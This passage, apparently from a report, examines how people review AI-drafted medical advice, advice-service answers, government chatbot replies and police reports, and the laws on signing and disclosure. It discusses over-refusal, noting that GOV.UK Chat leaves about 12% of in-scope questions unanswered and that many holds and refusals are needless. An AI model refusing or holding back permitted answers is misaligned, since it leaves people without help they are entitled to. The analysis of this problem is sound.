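The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an urgent condition. Another explained when to seek emergency care, which was also the advice missing from g-AMIE's draft about the stomach bleed. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Counting only stopped chats would understate how useful the supervision was.

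Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true stop rate could be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded patients who were pregnant, needed emergency care or had mental health complaints, and participants knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. Screening missed two patients, who turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that differed from the reason on their booking. A service that excludes topics in advance therefore still needs to recognise them mid-conversation.

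This form of supervision takes a lot of physician time. Each chat needed one doctor for its full length and the discussion afterward, and another for the appointment. The chats also required a laptop or desktop computer, and supervisors often had to help patients with passwords and screen sharing before the chat could begin.

The second doctor could not be relied on to check the first, since in 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned after appointments, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. When they had read it, they found it helpful in 75% of cases. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients, and the first diagnosis listed was right for 56%.

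Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that, without a control group, the study can't show whether AMIE improved care. A nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, may help to answer that question. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the randomised study as ongoing.

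### Who waits, and for what

| | g-AMIE | Mo | AMIE in the Boston clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the patient gets advice | After a physician approves it | Immediately | Immediately, as points to discuss at the appointment |
| When a physician reads it | After the interview, at any time | Within 15 minutes | As it appears |
| Strongest action available | Replace the message with a follow-up | Hide a message and take over | Stop the chat |
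| How often physicians took it | 4 of 60 cases | 3 of 1,265 messages | 0 of 100 chats |

g-AMIE offers the strongest guarantee of the three because it makes every patient wait. Apart from the occasional leak during the interview, no diagnosis reaches a patient without a physician's approval. The physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing, so she can review cases in batches, and interviews can continue when she is busy. Vedadi and colleagues argue that designs like Mo's are harder to scale because a doctor has to be available throughout.

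Holding every message for a physician's review delays good advice as much as bad advice. The overseers saw no clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message in 55% of scenarios, so by their own account more than half of the holds were needless. A few hours' delay hardly matters for a patient with a mild rash, but a patient who has asked about cancer may spend those hours worrying, and one with a stomach bleed may need to be in hospital.

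Mo avoids that delay but exposes patients to every error at least until the doctor notices it. This risk is easier to justify when advice is low-risk and patients are unlikely to act on it within minutes. The Boston design shortens the exposure to seconds without slowing the chat, if the supervisor is paying attention, which may be hard after dozens of uneventful chats. The design suits a first trial with real patients much better than a routine service, because it saves no physician time.

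A service can treat different kinds of advice differently. Wrongly telling someone with a possible bleed to wait at home can be fatal, while sending someone to hospital unnecessarily causes a wasted trip and some worry. The hold rule supports this distinction. If delaying an emergency warning does more harm than the review could prevent, h is greater than cL. Since p can't exceed 1, no level of doubt about the warning can then justify holding it.

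g-AMIE's rule, read literally, holds such warnings too, because "go to hospital now" is a recommendation tailored to the patient. Physicians could instead approve a fixed emergency notice in advance, which the system would show as soon as a patient mentioned a sign such as blood in vomit, while the diagnosis and the rest of the plan waited for review. Some patients would go to hospital for nothing, and the system would have to recognise the signs reliably. The Boston study can't show whether AMIE would, because none of its patients needed to go to an emergency department.

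## Public advice services: a supervisor's check and an automated refusal

g-AMIE's physicians can review cases when they have time, but a supervisor at Citizens Advice may have a client waiting on the phone while she reads a draft. Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free help with problems such as debt, benefits and housing. It advised 2.8 million people in England and Wales in 2024. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, and rising demand left supervisors with more questions than they could answer quickly. The offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford (SORT) built an AI assistant called Caddy to draft the answers. Since 2024 the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) has worked with Citizens Advice on a version that other advice services could use.

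### From question to approved answer

Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process, drawing on a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of SORT. Suppose a client has a letter about an overpaid benefit and wants to know how long she has to challenge it. The adviser types the question into Caddy through the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches two approved sources, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor sees the draft before the adviser does, clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and can add comments. If she approves it, the adviser receives the answer with any comments and explains it to the client in his own words.

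According to *Introducing Caddy*, the system's documentation, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments if she rejects the draft. This seems sensible, because he can't remember a wrong deadline he never read.

The client always speaks to a person but may not know that the person is using AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Sky News that callers wouldn't know (reposted by Newsio as *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, 2025).

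The adviser and the supervisor can therefore both catch errors before the model's answer reaches the client, but they can catch different kinds. The adviser has heard the client's whole story, so he may notice that an answer assumes the wrong kind of benefit. He is less likely to notice a wrong rule, because he asked the question to learn the rule, so catching that error is mostly the supervisor's job.

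The supervisor's approval also has a regulatory purpose. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Pearson explains that Caddy fits with the accreditation scheme for immigration advice because it doesn't give advice directly and a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every response.

### What the trial measured

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised trial but seems to have published only brief summaries of it. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that i.AI compared these advisers with a control group. Six local offices took part in the pilot, which lasted four to six weeks by Stanford Justice Innovation's account. The summaries don't give the number of advisers or the size of the control group. They also don't explain whether i.AI randomised advisers,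 calls or whole offices. If it randomised only six offices, one unusually good office could have produced much of the difference.

The main results were:

- 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to go to the adviser without revision.
- Caddy produced an answer, and a supervisor checked and returned it, in about four minutes.
- Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice.
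- They were 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Justice Innovation says the time to get a response fell from ten minutes to four, which it calls a 50% drop, although it is 60%. Sky News reported that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four, which is exactly half. The two figures measure different things, and both could be true if many calls needed no question to a supervisor.

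The last two results are advisers' own reports. On its project page, *Caddy*, i.AI omits this qualification and says that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve issues. Nobody seems to have followed up with clients to see whether their benefit was restored or their debt dealt with. The advisers also knew whether they had Caddy, and confidence is weak evidence of quality, as the doctors in Biro's experiment showed. A trainee whose answer a supervisor has approved has better grounds for confidence than those doctors did, but only if the supervisor is right.

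Evaluations can measure more than this. *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for American caseworkers who deal with benefits such as Medicaid. In the trial, the chatbot improved the accuracy of caseworkers' answers by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

### The other 20%

Supervisors revised or rejected the remaining fifth of Caddy's answers, and advisers then worked from the corrections or comments. Pearson's team found two main causes. Caddy's two sources didn't always cover specialised questions about welfare or debt, and advisers sometimes typed vague or incomplete questions. The team planned to add sources, train advisers to write better questions and have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

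No published breakdown shows how many of these answers were dangerously wrong and how many only needed an extra sentence. Some may have been fine, since a supervisor can rewrite a correct answer just to change the wording, as Wikipedia's translators often seem to have done.

The 80% is also an approval rate, although Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as the share of correct answers. No second expert appears to have reread the approved answers, so the share of faulty answers that the supervisors caught is unknown. If every answer they held back was faulty, i.AI's 80% is consistent with supervisors catching 90% of faulty answers, which would leave faults in about 3% of approved answers, or catching 70%, which would leave faults in about 11%.

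Supervisors had links to the sources in each draft, but a client was often waiting while they checked. Comparing a draft with its sources could also miss omissions, since an answer may match its source perfectly and still leave out a second benefit the client could claim.

### From every answer to "when needed"

In March 2025 Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every AI-generated response. An audience member at a session run by SCVO, the membership body for Scottish charities, asked whether this step was unnecessary and whether the money would be better spent on training. Pearson called the review a crucial safeguard. i.AI kept the rule in April, when it announced plans to try Caddy in government departments.

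However, some advisers had complained about waiting for supervisors in low-risk cases, and the team was already exploring whether experienced advisers could approve answers themselves. It also wanted to build a bank of vetted, "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a new review.

On 2 July 2026, i.AI's website had two incompatible descriptions of how Caddy's responses were reviewed. The project page still said that advisers and supervisors always reviewed the content, while another page, *Frontline services*, said that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". The second description is probably newer, because its page mentions over 40 local offices using Caddy and the project page mentions six. The "when needed" wording was still on the site in September, on a page titled *Building better frontline services*.

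*Seeing the System*, Macleod and Austin's study of Caddy as a combination of people, sources, software and records, comes closest to confirming this. Austin is affiliated with both SORT and Manchester Metropolitan University. Their list of roles in AI-supported advice includes "supervisors review exceptions; advisers authorise outputs". They also say that whether the adviser requested supervision may matter if somebody challenges the advice. The list also covers developers and cloud providers and may describe such systems in general, so it doesn't prove how Caddy now works.

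Caddy therefore probably moved from universal to selective review by a supervisor sometime between April 2025 and July 2026, although someone at i.AI may simply have worded a sentence loosely. Neither i.AI nor Citizens Advice seems to have announced a change, given a reason for it, explained what triggers a check or published evidence that the new arrangement is safe.

Speed is the most obvious motive. A language model can draft an answer from a few web pages in seconds, so most of the four minutes was probably spent waiting for the supervisor to become free and read it. Growth could be another motive, though each new office presumably has its own supervisors.

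The trigger for a check matters more than the motive. If advisers decide when to ask for one, they have to recognise when an answer might be wrong, which is hardest for the trainees Caddy was meant to help. If checks are triggered by topic, Citizens Advice could send every immigration answer to an accredited supervisor, and Pearson's account of the accreditation rules suggests it would have to. If the software requests a check when the model's confidence is low, it could miss an answer based on an out-of-date page, because nothing would lower that confidence.

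The trial's results can't justify selective review by themselves, because they don't show whether the fifth of answers that need revision can be identified in advance. Suppose a trigger sends 300 of 1,000 answers to supervisors, including 150 of the 200 that need revision. The other 50 would be among the 700 answers that go to advisers unchecked, a fault rate of 7%. That is well above the 2.9% hold threshold from the earlier example, so if the faults are serious, a supervisor should check those 700 answers too. To get below the threshold, the trigger would have to find at least 180 of the 200. Caddy may well have improved since the pilot, in which case fewer answers would need revision.

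i.AI could test this cheaply. Universal review leaves a supervisor's decision on every answer, so the team could apply a proposed trigger to old cases and count the rejected answers it would have released, much as Bindschaedler and colleagues did with translations. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* commits the incubator to randomised trials or similar methods where possible once a tool reaches its beta stage, and a change in who approves the answers seems important enough to deserve one. The 90% approval rating that i.AI now reports is no substitute, since it shows how many advisers like Caddy.

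Even with a selective gate, the adviser would still read every answer before the client hears it. Besides the causal power and epistemic access that any reviewer needs, Macleod and Austin want the reviewer to see the dates of the sources and record what they saw and did. Caddy shows advisers where each answer comes from. A trial could measure whether a trainee can spot a mistake with that information.

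### GOV.UK Chat: no reviewer before release

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions directly, using the guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service built it and officially launched it in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that, after an unpublicised launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the official launch.

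No official reads an answer before the user does. Under the heading "Human review", the system's transparency record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, explains that users can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them. In other words, the reviewer is the person who needed the answer. The gate itself consists of rules and models, which Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the record describe:

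1. Software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in the question. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model decides what kind of message it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and picks a type of response. A guardrail also blocks inappropriate questions.
3. The system finds relevant passages on GOV.UK, and the model drafts an answer from them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer.
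4. Another model checks the draft for problems with tone and quality, and for anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

The personal data rule must cause some needless holds. If someone pastes in an email address to ask whether a message about a tax refund is genuine, the system would presumably reject the question. But the harm is small, because the user learns why and can delete the address and try again.

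Staff review some conversations after release, when automated monitoring flags a possible problem.

### What the pilots found

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and a later one in the app with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds.

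In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages are based on only 45 responses and correspond to 33 and 29 people. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 59% to 84% for usefulness and 50% to 77% for satisfaction. Only about 7% of the app's testers answered, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

| | Caddy in its pilot | GOV.UK Chat in the app pilot |
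|---|---|---|
| Who receives the answer | An adviser, who explains it to the client | A member of the public |
| What releases it | A supervisor | Automated checks |
| Time to get an answer | About 4 minutes | 10.7 seconds on average |
| Share released | 80% of answers, unrevised | 88% of in-scope questions answered |
| After a hold | The adviser works from the supervisor's comments | The user rephrases, reads the guidance or looks elsewhere |

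Even an automated gate delays answers. Satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster answers, and users liked a version that showed the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. But the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails to offer that version.

The refusal rate is harder to establish. In the latest figures, GOV.UK Chat left about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, after the team had set it up to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, though the guidance may have been too thin to answer some of the questions safely. If the accuracy score covers only answered questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an answer with an error or omission, and 12 got no answer.

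The Government Digital Service doesn't seem to have published the share of all questions that the system declines. App users asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 that were in scope. The overall share without an answer would be about 12% if all the other questions were in scope too, and about 56% if none were. The 56% would include greetings and jokes as well as questions from people who needed help with their own case.

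The checks also can't catch every unhelpful answer. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes asking the chatbot whether you start paying income tax when you earn £12,570 a year. It correctly said no, because tax starts on the next penny, but the consumer group thought this could mislead somebody working out when deductions begin. The answer would pass a check against the guidance, but one of Caddy's supervisors could have added in her comments that tax starts just above that amount.

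### After a refusal

GOV.UK Chat doesn't hand users over to a person when it declines a question. According to Which?, it tells people who ask about something unrelated to government that it can't answer, and invites another question. It also avoids giving direct financial or legal advice when a question depends on the user's circumstances. This resembles g-AMIE's rule against giving medical advice, but a physician takes over from g-AMIE afterward.

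Some pilot users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information. The Government Digital Service plans to connect them to the right department within the same chat. But in March 2026 it called this a longer-term aim, and in May it was still exploring how to help people who need to contact a department. Several people posted their own cases in the comments under its announcements, including one whose electronic visa wouldn't link to an account, a problem that published guidance could not have fixed.

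SORT has tried to build the handoff into its energy chatbot, Sparky, from the start. Sparky answers general questions from the public at any hour and passes complex queries from vulnerable users to a trained adviser. The team's own description of Sparky, in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), gives no figures for accuracy or for how many queries are passed on. The team was also discussing with the national charity how Sparky could contribute to a "client facing Caddy". Such a service would depart from the first of Citizens Advice's original principles for Caddy, that clients always speak to a person.

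A handoff works only if somebody is free to take the case. If every question in GOV.UK Chat's first seven weeks had been in scope and 12% had gone to a person, an unadvertised app feature would have produced about 1,800 cases, or 37 a day. Advice charities would struggle to take on many more cases. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that half of the member organisations that responded to a survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity.

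People who can't get an answer may well ask a general chatbot instead. AdviceUK's poll found that 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for help with a problem such as money, benefits or housing, although 81% agreed that AI can't replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. In the Government Digital Service's own tests, GOV.UK Chat was more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. A refusal that sends someone to one of those assistants could therefore leave them with a worse answer than the one the automated check held back.

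## Police reports and the legal weight of a signature

Someone who gets a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat can check it against the guidance, but a wrong sentence in a police report may help keep a person in jail before he or his lawyer has read it. The officer may also have to defend that sentence under oath a year later. An officer who approves an AI-drafted report takes responsibility for it by signing, and courts and lawmakers have begun to ask what that signature proves.

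### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, launched a report-drafting tool called Draft One in April 2024. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), the company said trials had saved officers about an hour of paperwork a day.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer uses the software to write a report. When he stops recording, the audio goes to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later he can start a draft. He chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether he made an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details he might add, which he can type or dictate. A language model then writes the narrative in the first person, as the officer, and he edits it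 with the transcript alongside.

The model works from audio, not video, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. Axon advises officers to describe what they see while the camera is running. If an officer notices a broken lock but doesn't mention it, they have to remember to add it to the report later.

One default setting could weaken an officer's review. When a department creates a new type of user account, people with that account can read transcripts but cannot play the recordings unless an administrator allows it. An officer without access to the recordings would check the draft against the transcript it was generated from, and a word the software misheard would appear in both.

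### What each check can prove

An officer may face four checks before he can file the report:

| Check | Can the department turn it off? | What passing it shows | How to pass without reading closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks marked "INSERT" where the audio lacked a detail | Apparently not | He dealt with every blank | Delete the blanks |
| Planted errors | Yes | He noticed some absurd sentences | Skim for nonsense |
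| Minimum change of 10% to 40% of the words | Yes, or make it advisory | He added, moved or deleted that much text | Move a paragraph |
| Signed statement of review | It can change the wording | He accepted responsibility | Type his name |

The planted errors come closest to testing whether the officer read the draft. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The software blocks the report until the officer removes the planted errors, which avoids the danger a hospital would face if a doctor missed one in a reply to a patient.

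But finding a squirrel shows only that he would notice nonsense, and he could still approve a more realistic mistake. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes one that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on camera that there were no threats. Police found the error while testing the tool on an old case.

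The planted errors don't provide a catch rate either, because the software won't accept a report until the officer has removed all of them. The number missed on the first attempt would be more informative, but Axon's guide doesn't mention recording it.

The minimum change has the same weakness as Wikipedia's limits on unedited translation. In a 400-word draft, an officer could meet a 10% requirement by moving one 40-word paragraph. Text typed into the blanks also counts, so he might reach 10% without changing a sentence the model wrote.

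In the standard signed statement, the officer confirms that he has reviewed the report in detail, that it matches his recollection and that he is willing to testify to its accuracy. If his department uses another company's records system, he signs before copying the text into it, so Draft One cannot tie his signature to the version he files. He can also copy up to half the draft in short pieces before the software asks him to sign.

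### Which departments use the optional checks

Nobody seems to have published a count of the departments that use planted errors or a minimum change, and the known cases vary. In Summit County, Utah, six patrol deputies tried Draft One for 90 days with planted errors switched on. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the sheriff's office considered the setting necessary to make deputies read carefully. The setting also reduced the time savings, and the office dropped the tool. Nearby Heber City had the setting off, and its police chief didn't know it existed.

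The police department in Warren, Michigan, uses planted errors and requires officers to write 10% of each narrative, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. The city's police commissioner acknowledged that AI did most of the writing but pointed out that officers still had to attest to the result.

Departments also decide which incidents officers can use Draft One for. By default, it does not write reports about felonies or any incident that led to an arrest, but a department can lift both restrictions. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows it only where there is no criminal charge, while Warren allows it for any crime. The officer enters the incident type, so he could get around a restriction by changing his answer, but the log would show the change.

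### The Manchester trial

Summit County's deputies found that careful checking used up much of the time saved. The first randomised trial suggests that Draft One may have saved little time in the first place. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, who had Draft One with 43 who wrote reports as usual. Across 755 reports, it found no significant difference in the time between opening and submitting a report.

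The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, because a few reports took far longer than the rest. A second analysis used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of those reports. It found a saving of about 2%, with an interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 82% reduction that Axon had publicised from one department's testing, but it can't rule out a saving of 10%.

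Adams and colleagues suggest that writing the narrative is only part of the work of completing a report. Officers also have to make a separate entry for every witness, suspect and piece of property, and many already use templates for common incidents. A better model than the 2024 version might improve the narrative, but it wouldn't shorten the data entry. The trial also covered only one department, and one of the researchers worked there.

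For *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) went back to the same officers to ask about their experience. About half of them thought the tool had saved them time, the criminologist Ian Adams says in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). This is a good reason to be cautious about testimonials like that of a Heber City sergeant, who says Code Four, a rival tool, saves him six to eight hours a week. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, concluded that Draft One did not save time, because officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said.

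### Whether a supervisor would notice

A signed report normally goes to a supervisor, who can send it back. Heber City's chief is relying on supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports that officers let through. Adams and other researchers tested this second check with 92 officers of sergeant rank or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 22 years. These reviewers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the civil liberties group ACLU, 20 of the reports were drafted with Draft One, but the reviewers did not know which.

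The reviewers identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They rated these reports similar in overall quality but less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The accuracy difference had a p-value of 0.038, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested six qualities. If AI made no difference to any of them and the scores were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of a result that strong on at least one. All six scores favored the reports written without AI, but scores for the same report tend to move together, so their agreement adds less evidence than six independent results would. The accuracy ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers, not a count of errors against the footage.

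Experienced police managers rated AI-assisted reports as less complete than the others, but they approved about 22% of each kind. They would have held the rest, so even a very high hold rate did not single out the AI-assisted reports. The ACLU concludes that AI prose may fool other people but not experienced police managers, and the managers' ratings support that better than their decisions do. If the assessments were spread evenly, only about 89 concerned AI-assisted reports, so the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points in approval rates. Still, there is no sign that supervisors make up for what officers miss. A supervisor who reads only the report has no easy way to know about a broken lock that nobody mentioned on the recording.

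### The officer who became a frog

The best-known mistake in an AI-drafted police report is not as well documented as its fame suggests. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that a draft in Heber City had described an officer turning into a frog. A sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the account a month later.

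Park Record places the incident in a different Utah city, West Jordan. Heber City's police chief had told the city council about the frog in late October, before his own department's trials began. He had heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the West Jordan police. In the chief's version, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and a magic book also started granting wishes. The story probably moved from one department to the other, though it's possible that both had remarkably similar errors within weeks of each other.

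An officer would probably have deleted the sentence about the frog before signing the report, but no first-hand account confirms that this happened. Sims says in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the officer caught the error before filing, but gives no source. FOX 13 News and Park Record don't say whether anyone did. The chief recalls reading the report and thinking an officer could have written it until he reached the frog, so somebody had kept a copy, though it may have been only a draft.

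Draft One also has a setting that inserts errors like the frog on purpose. With that setting on, an officer might assume the frog was a planted error and delete it without checking what else from the television had ended up in the report.

### When the draft changes the memory

An officer who signs the standard statement confirms that the report matches his recollection. That is useful evidence only if the AI draft hasn't altered his recollection. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it. Some read a version with errors, which significantly impaired their memory of the incident.

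Actively looking for errors and watching the body-camera footage largely prevented the damage. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there may be harder to mislead. But the result supports giving officers access to the recording as well as the transcript. It may also support planting errors, if looking for them makes officers look for other mistakes.

Adams also expects officers to remember less of a report they reviewed than of one they wrote. He recommends that they start with their own notes, have the model organize them, and edit every sentence. That would keep more of the officer's own thinking in the report but lose much of the time the tool is meant to save.

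### Drafts that nobody kept

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the original was gone. If the final report contained an invented threat, nobody could show whether the officer or the model had written it. A department also couldn't tell whether its officers were correcting many errors or none. An Axon product manager had said the company did this deliberately to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

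Axon told Ars Technica (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that the design matches ordinary police practice, in which only the final report is saved. Another Axon manager compared it to a word processor, since officers who type their own reports don't have to keep every version. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. EFF's argument is stronger. Unlike an officer's own discarded draft, which shows how he revised his account, a discarded AI draft is the only record of what he had to correct.

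Axon also points out that the software logs who used it, when, and with which recordings. The log shows when the officer requested a draft and when he signed it, and the time between them is the most he could have spent reviewing it. If he signed an 800-word report one minute after requesting it, he can't have read it properly. A gap of an hour doesn't show that he read it carefully, because he may have been answering another call.

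Even these logs were hard to use when EFF investigated, because departments had to go through them one officer or one report at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list their AI-drafted reports. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, but only because each ended with a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon was better placed to study officers' edits. Its *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's report, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the submitted reports and summarises what officers changed. Participating departments can withdraw. The comparison was therefore technically possible, but the departments, defence lawyers and courts that needed it could not make it themselves.

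The product has since changed. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers. It also describes a setting, scheduled for release in December 2025, that saves the model's draft as it stood before the officer started editing. The setting is available only in the United States and is off by default. It doesn't save the notes the officer typed or dictated beforehand. A lawyer comparing this draft with the final report could see what the officer changed, but not which facts in the draft had come from him.

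### How a court weighed the signature

In November 2026, police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's report ended with Axon's standard statement of review. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Daniel Fenzel, a county court commissioner, found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report contained so little information about how much AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge for a different reason, a lack of evidence that the alleged victim feared imminent injury.

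In the other case, Fenzel released a man suspected of drunk driving. A state trooper had used a tool called Truleo, and the disclosure said all the facts were based on the trooper's account. That account was not included, so Fenzel couldn't tell what the trooper had written and what the AI had. Gilbert police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised such concerns.

The county attorney's office has suggested new wording in which the officer states that AI was only a writing aid and that he provided all the facts. This would be accurate for an officer who used AI to tidy up his own report, but not for a typical Draft One report, where the model takes many of the facts from the recording. An officer who signed the statement in that case could face awkward questions in court.

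Prosecutors elsewhere disagree about whether to accept these reports. Those in King County, Washington, refuse them, while a sheriff's office in Kent County, Michigan, says its prosecutors find them more thorough than some that officers type themselves.

### California and Utah: signing and keeping the draft

California's *SB 524* took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers police reports that AI drafts from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. Every page must name the AI program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" (LCW, *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, 2025).

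The officer must also sign to verify the report's accuracy. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and any footage the draft was based on. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present an error the officer corrected as something the officer once claimed.

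A California department could use first drafts and footage to measure how well its officers review. Someone could compare the first drafts of 200 reports with the recordings and count how many of the errors the officers had corrected. That would give a catch rate from real cases, which even the research on doctors lacks.

Departments can still make mistakes in keeping drafts, because they have to switch on Axon's retention setting, and one option deletes each draft when the department deletes the recording. Axon warns against that option for departments that keep reports longer than recordings. Draft One can also now write a report from typed notes alone, which the law may not cover because typed notes are neither a recording nor dictation.

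Utah passed a simpler law, SB 180, in 2025. According to EFF, it requires a police report written wholly or partly by generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that he checked the report for accuracy. A department could comply without keeping the first draft, so a court might have no way to test the officer's certification.

### The EU: review instead of a label

In California and Utah, police must disclose the use of AI in a report, however carefully the officer reviewed it. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, instead exempts some human-reviewed text from disclosure. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility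 for publishing it.

Suppose a local newspaper uses a language model to summarise a council meeting. It must label the published summary unless an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

| | California | Utah | EU, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a label still required after review? | Yes, on every page | Yes | No |
| Who answers for the text? | The officer who signs | The officer who certifies it | A person or organisation with editorial responsibility |
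| Must anyone keep the AI's draft? | Yes | No | No |

The EU rule gives publishers a reason to review content, but also to claim a review when they barely looked at it. The Act sets no standard for how thorough the review must be and doesn't require a signature. A publisher that wrongly omits the label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so it would be wise to keep proof of the review.

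In its first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, the European Commission suggested that publishers relying on the exception could supply that proof by recording who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. The record would tie the approval to a particular text, as a guarded commit does. But without the AI's original draft, an inspector still couldn't tell whether the editor had corrected anything.

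## How needless holds and refusals change users' trust

Readers rarely see a publisher's review records, so their trust depends more on what happens to them, such as a late answer or a refusal that makes no sense. Reviewers can lose trust too, if most flags turn out to be wrong. A teacher who finds nothing wrong with nineteen of twenty flagged quizzes may start approving flagged quizzes unread. Her pupils never see the flags, but they may give up on the tool if they keep waiting for quizzes.

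What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about behaviour. It points out that chat records show what users write next but little about what they believe or decide afterward. A user who is furious about a refusal may come back the next day because no other free service exists, and one who gives a polite rating may never return.

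### False alarms and the people who check them

The best evidence on reviewers comes from research on alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), the technical report behind a 2007 journal article. Thirty-two students used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms with different error patterns.

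| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 40 trials with no failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses in 40 trials with a failure | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Response time after a correct alarm | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
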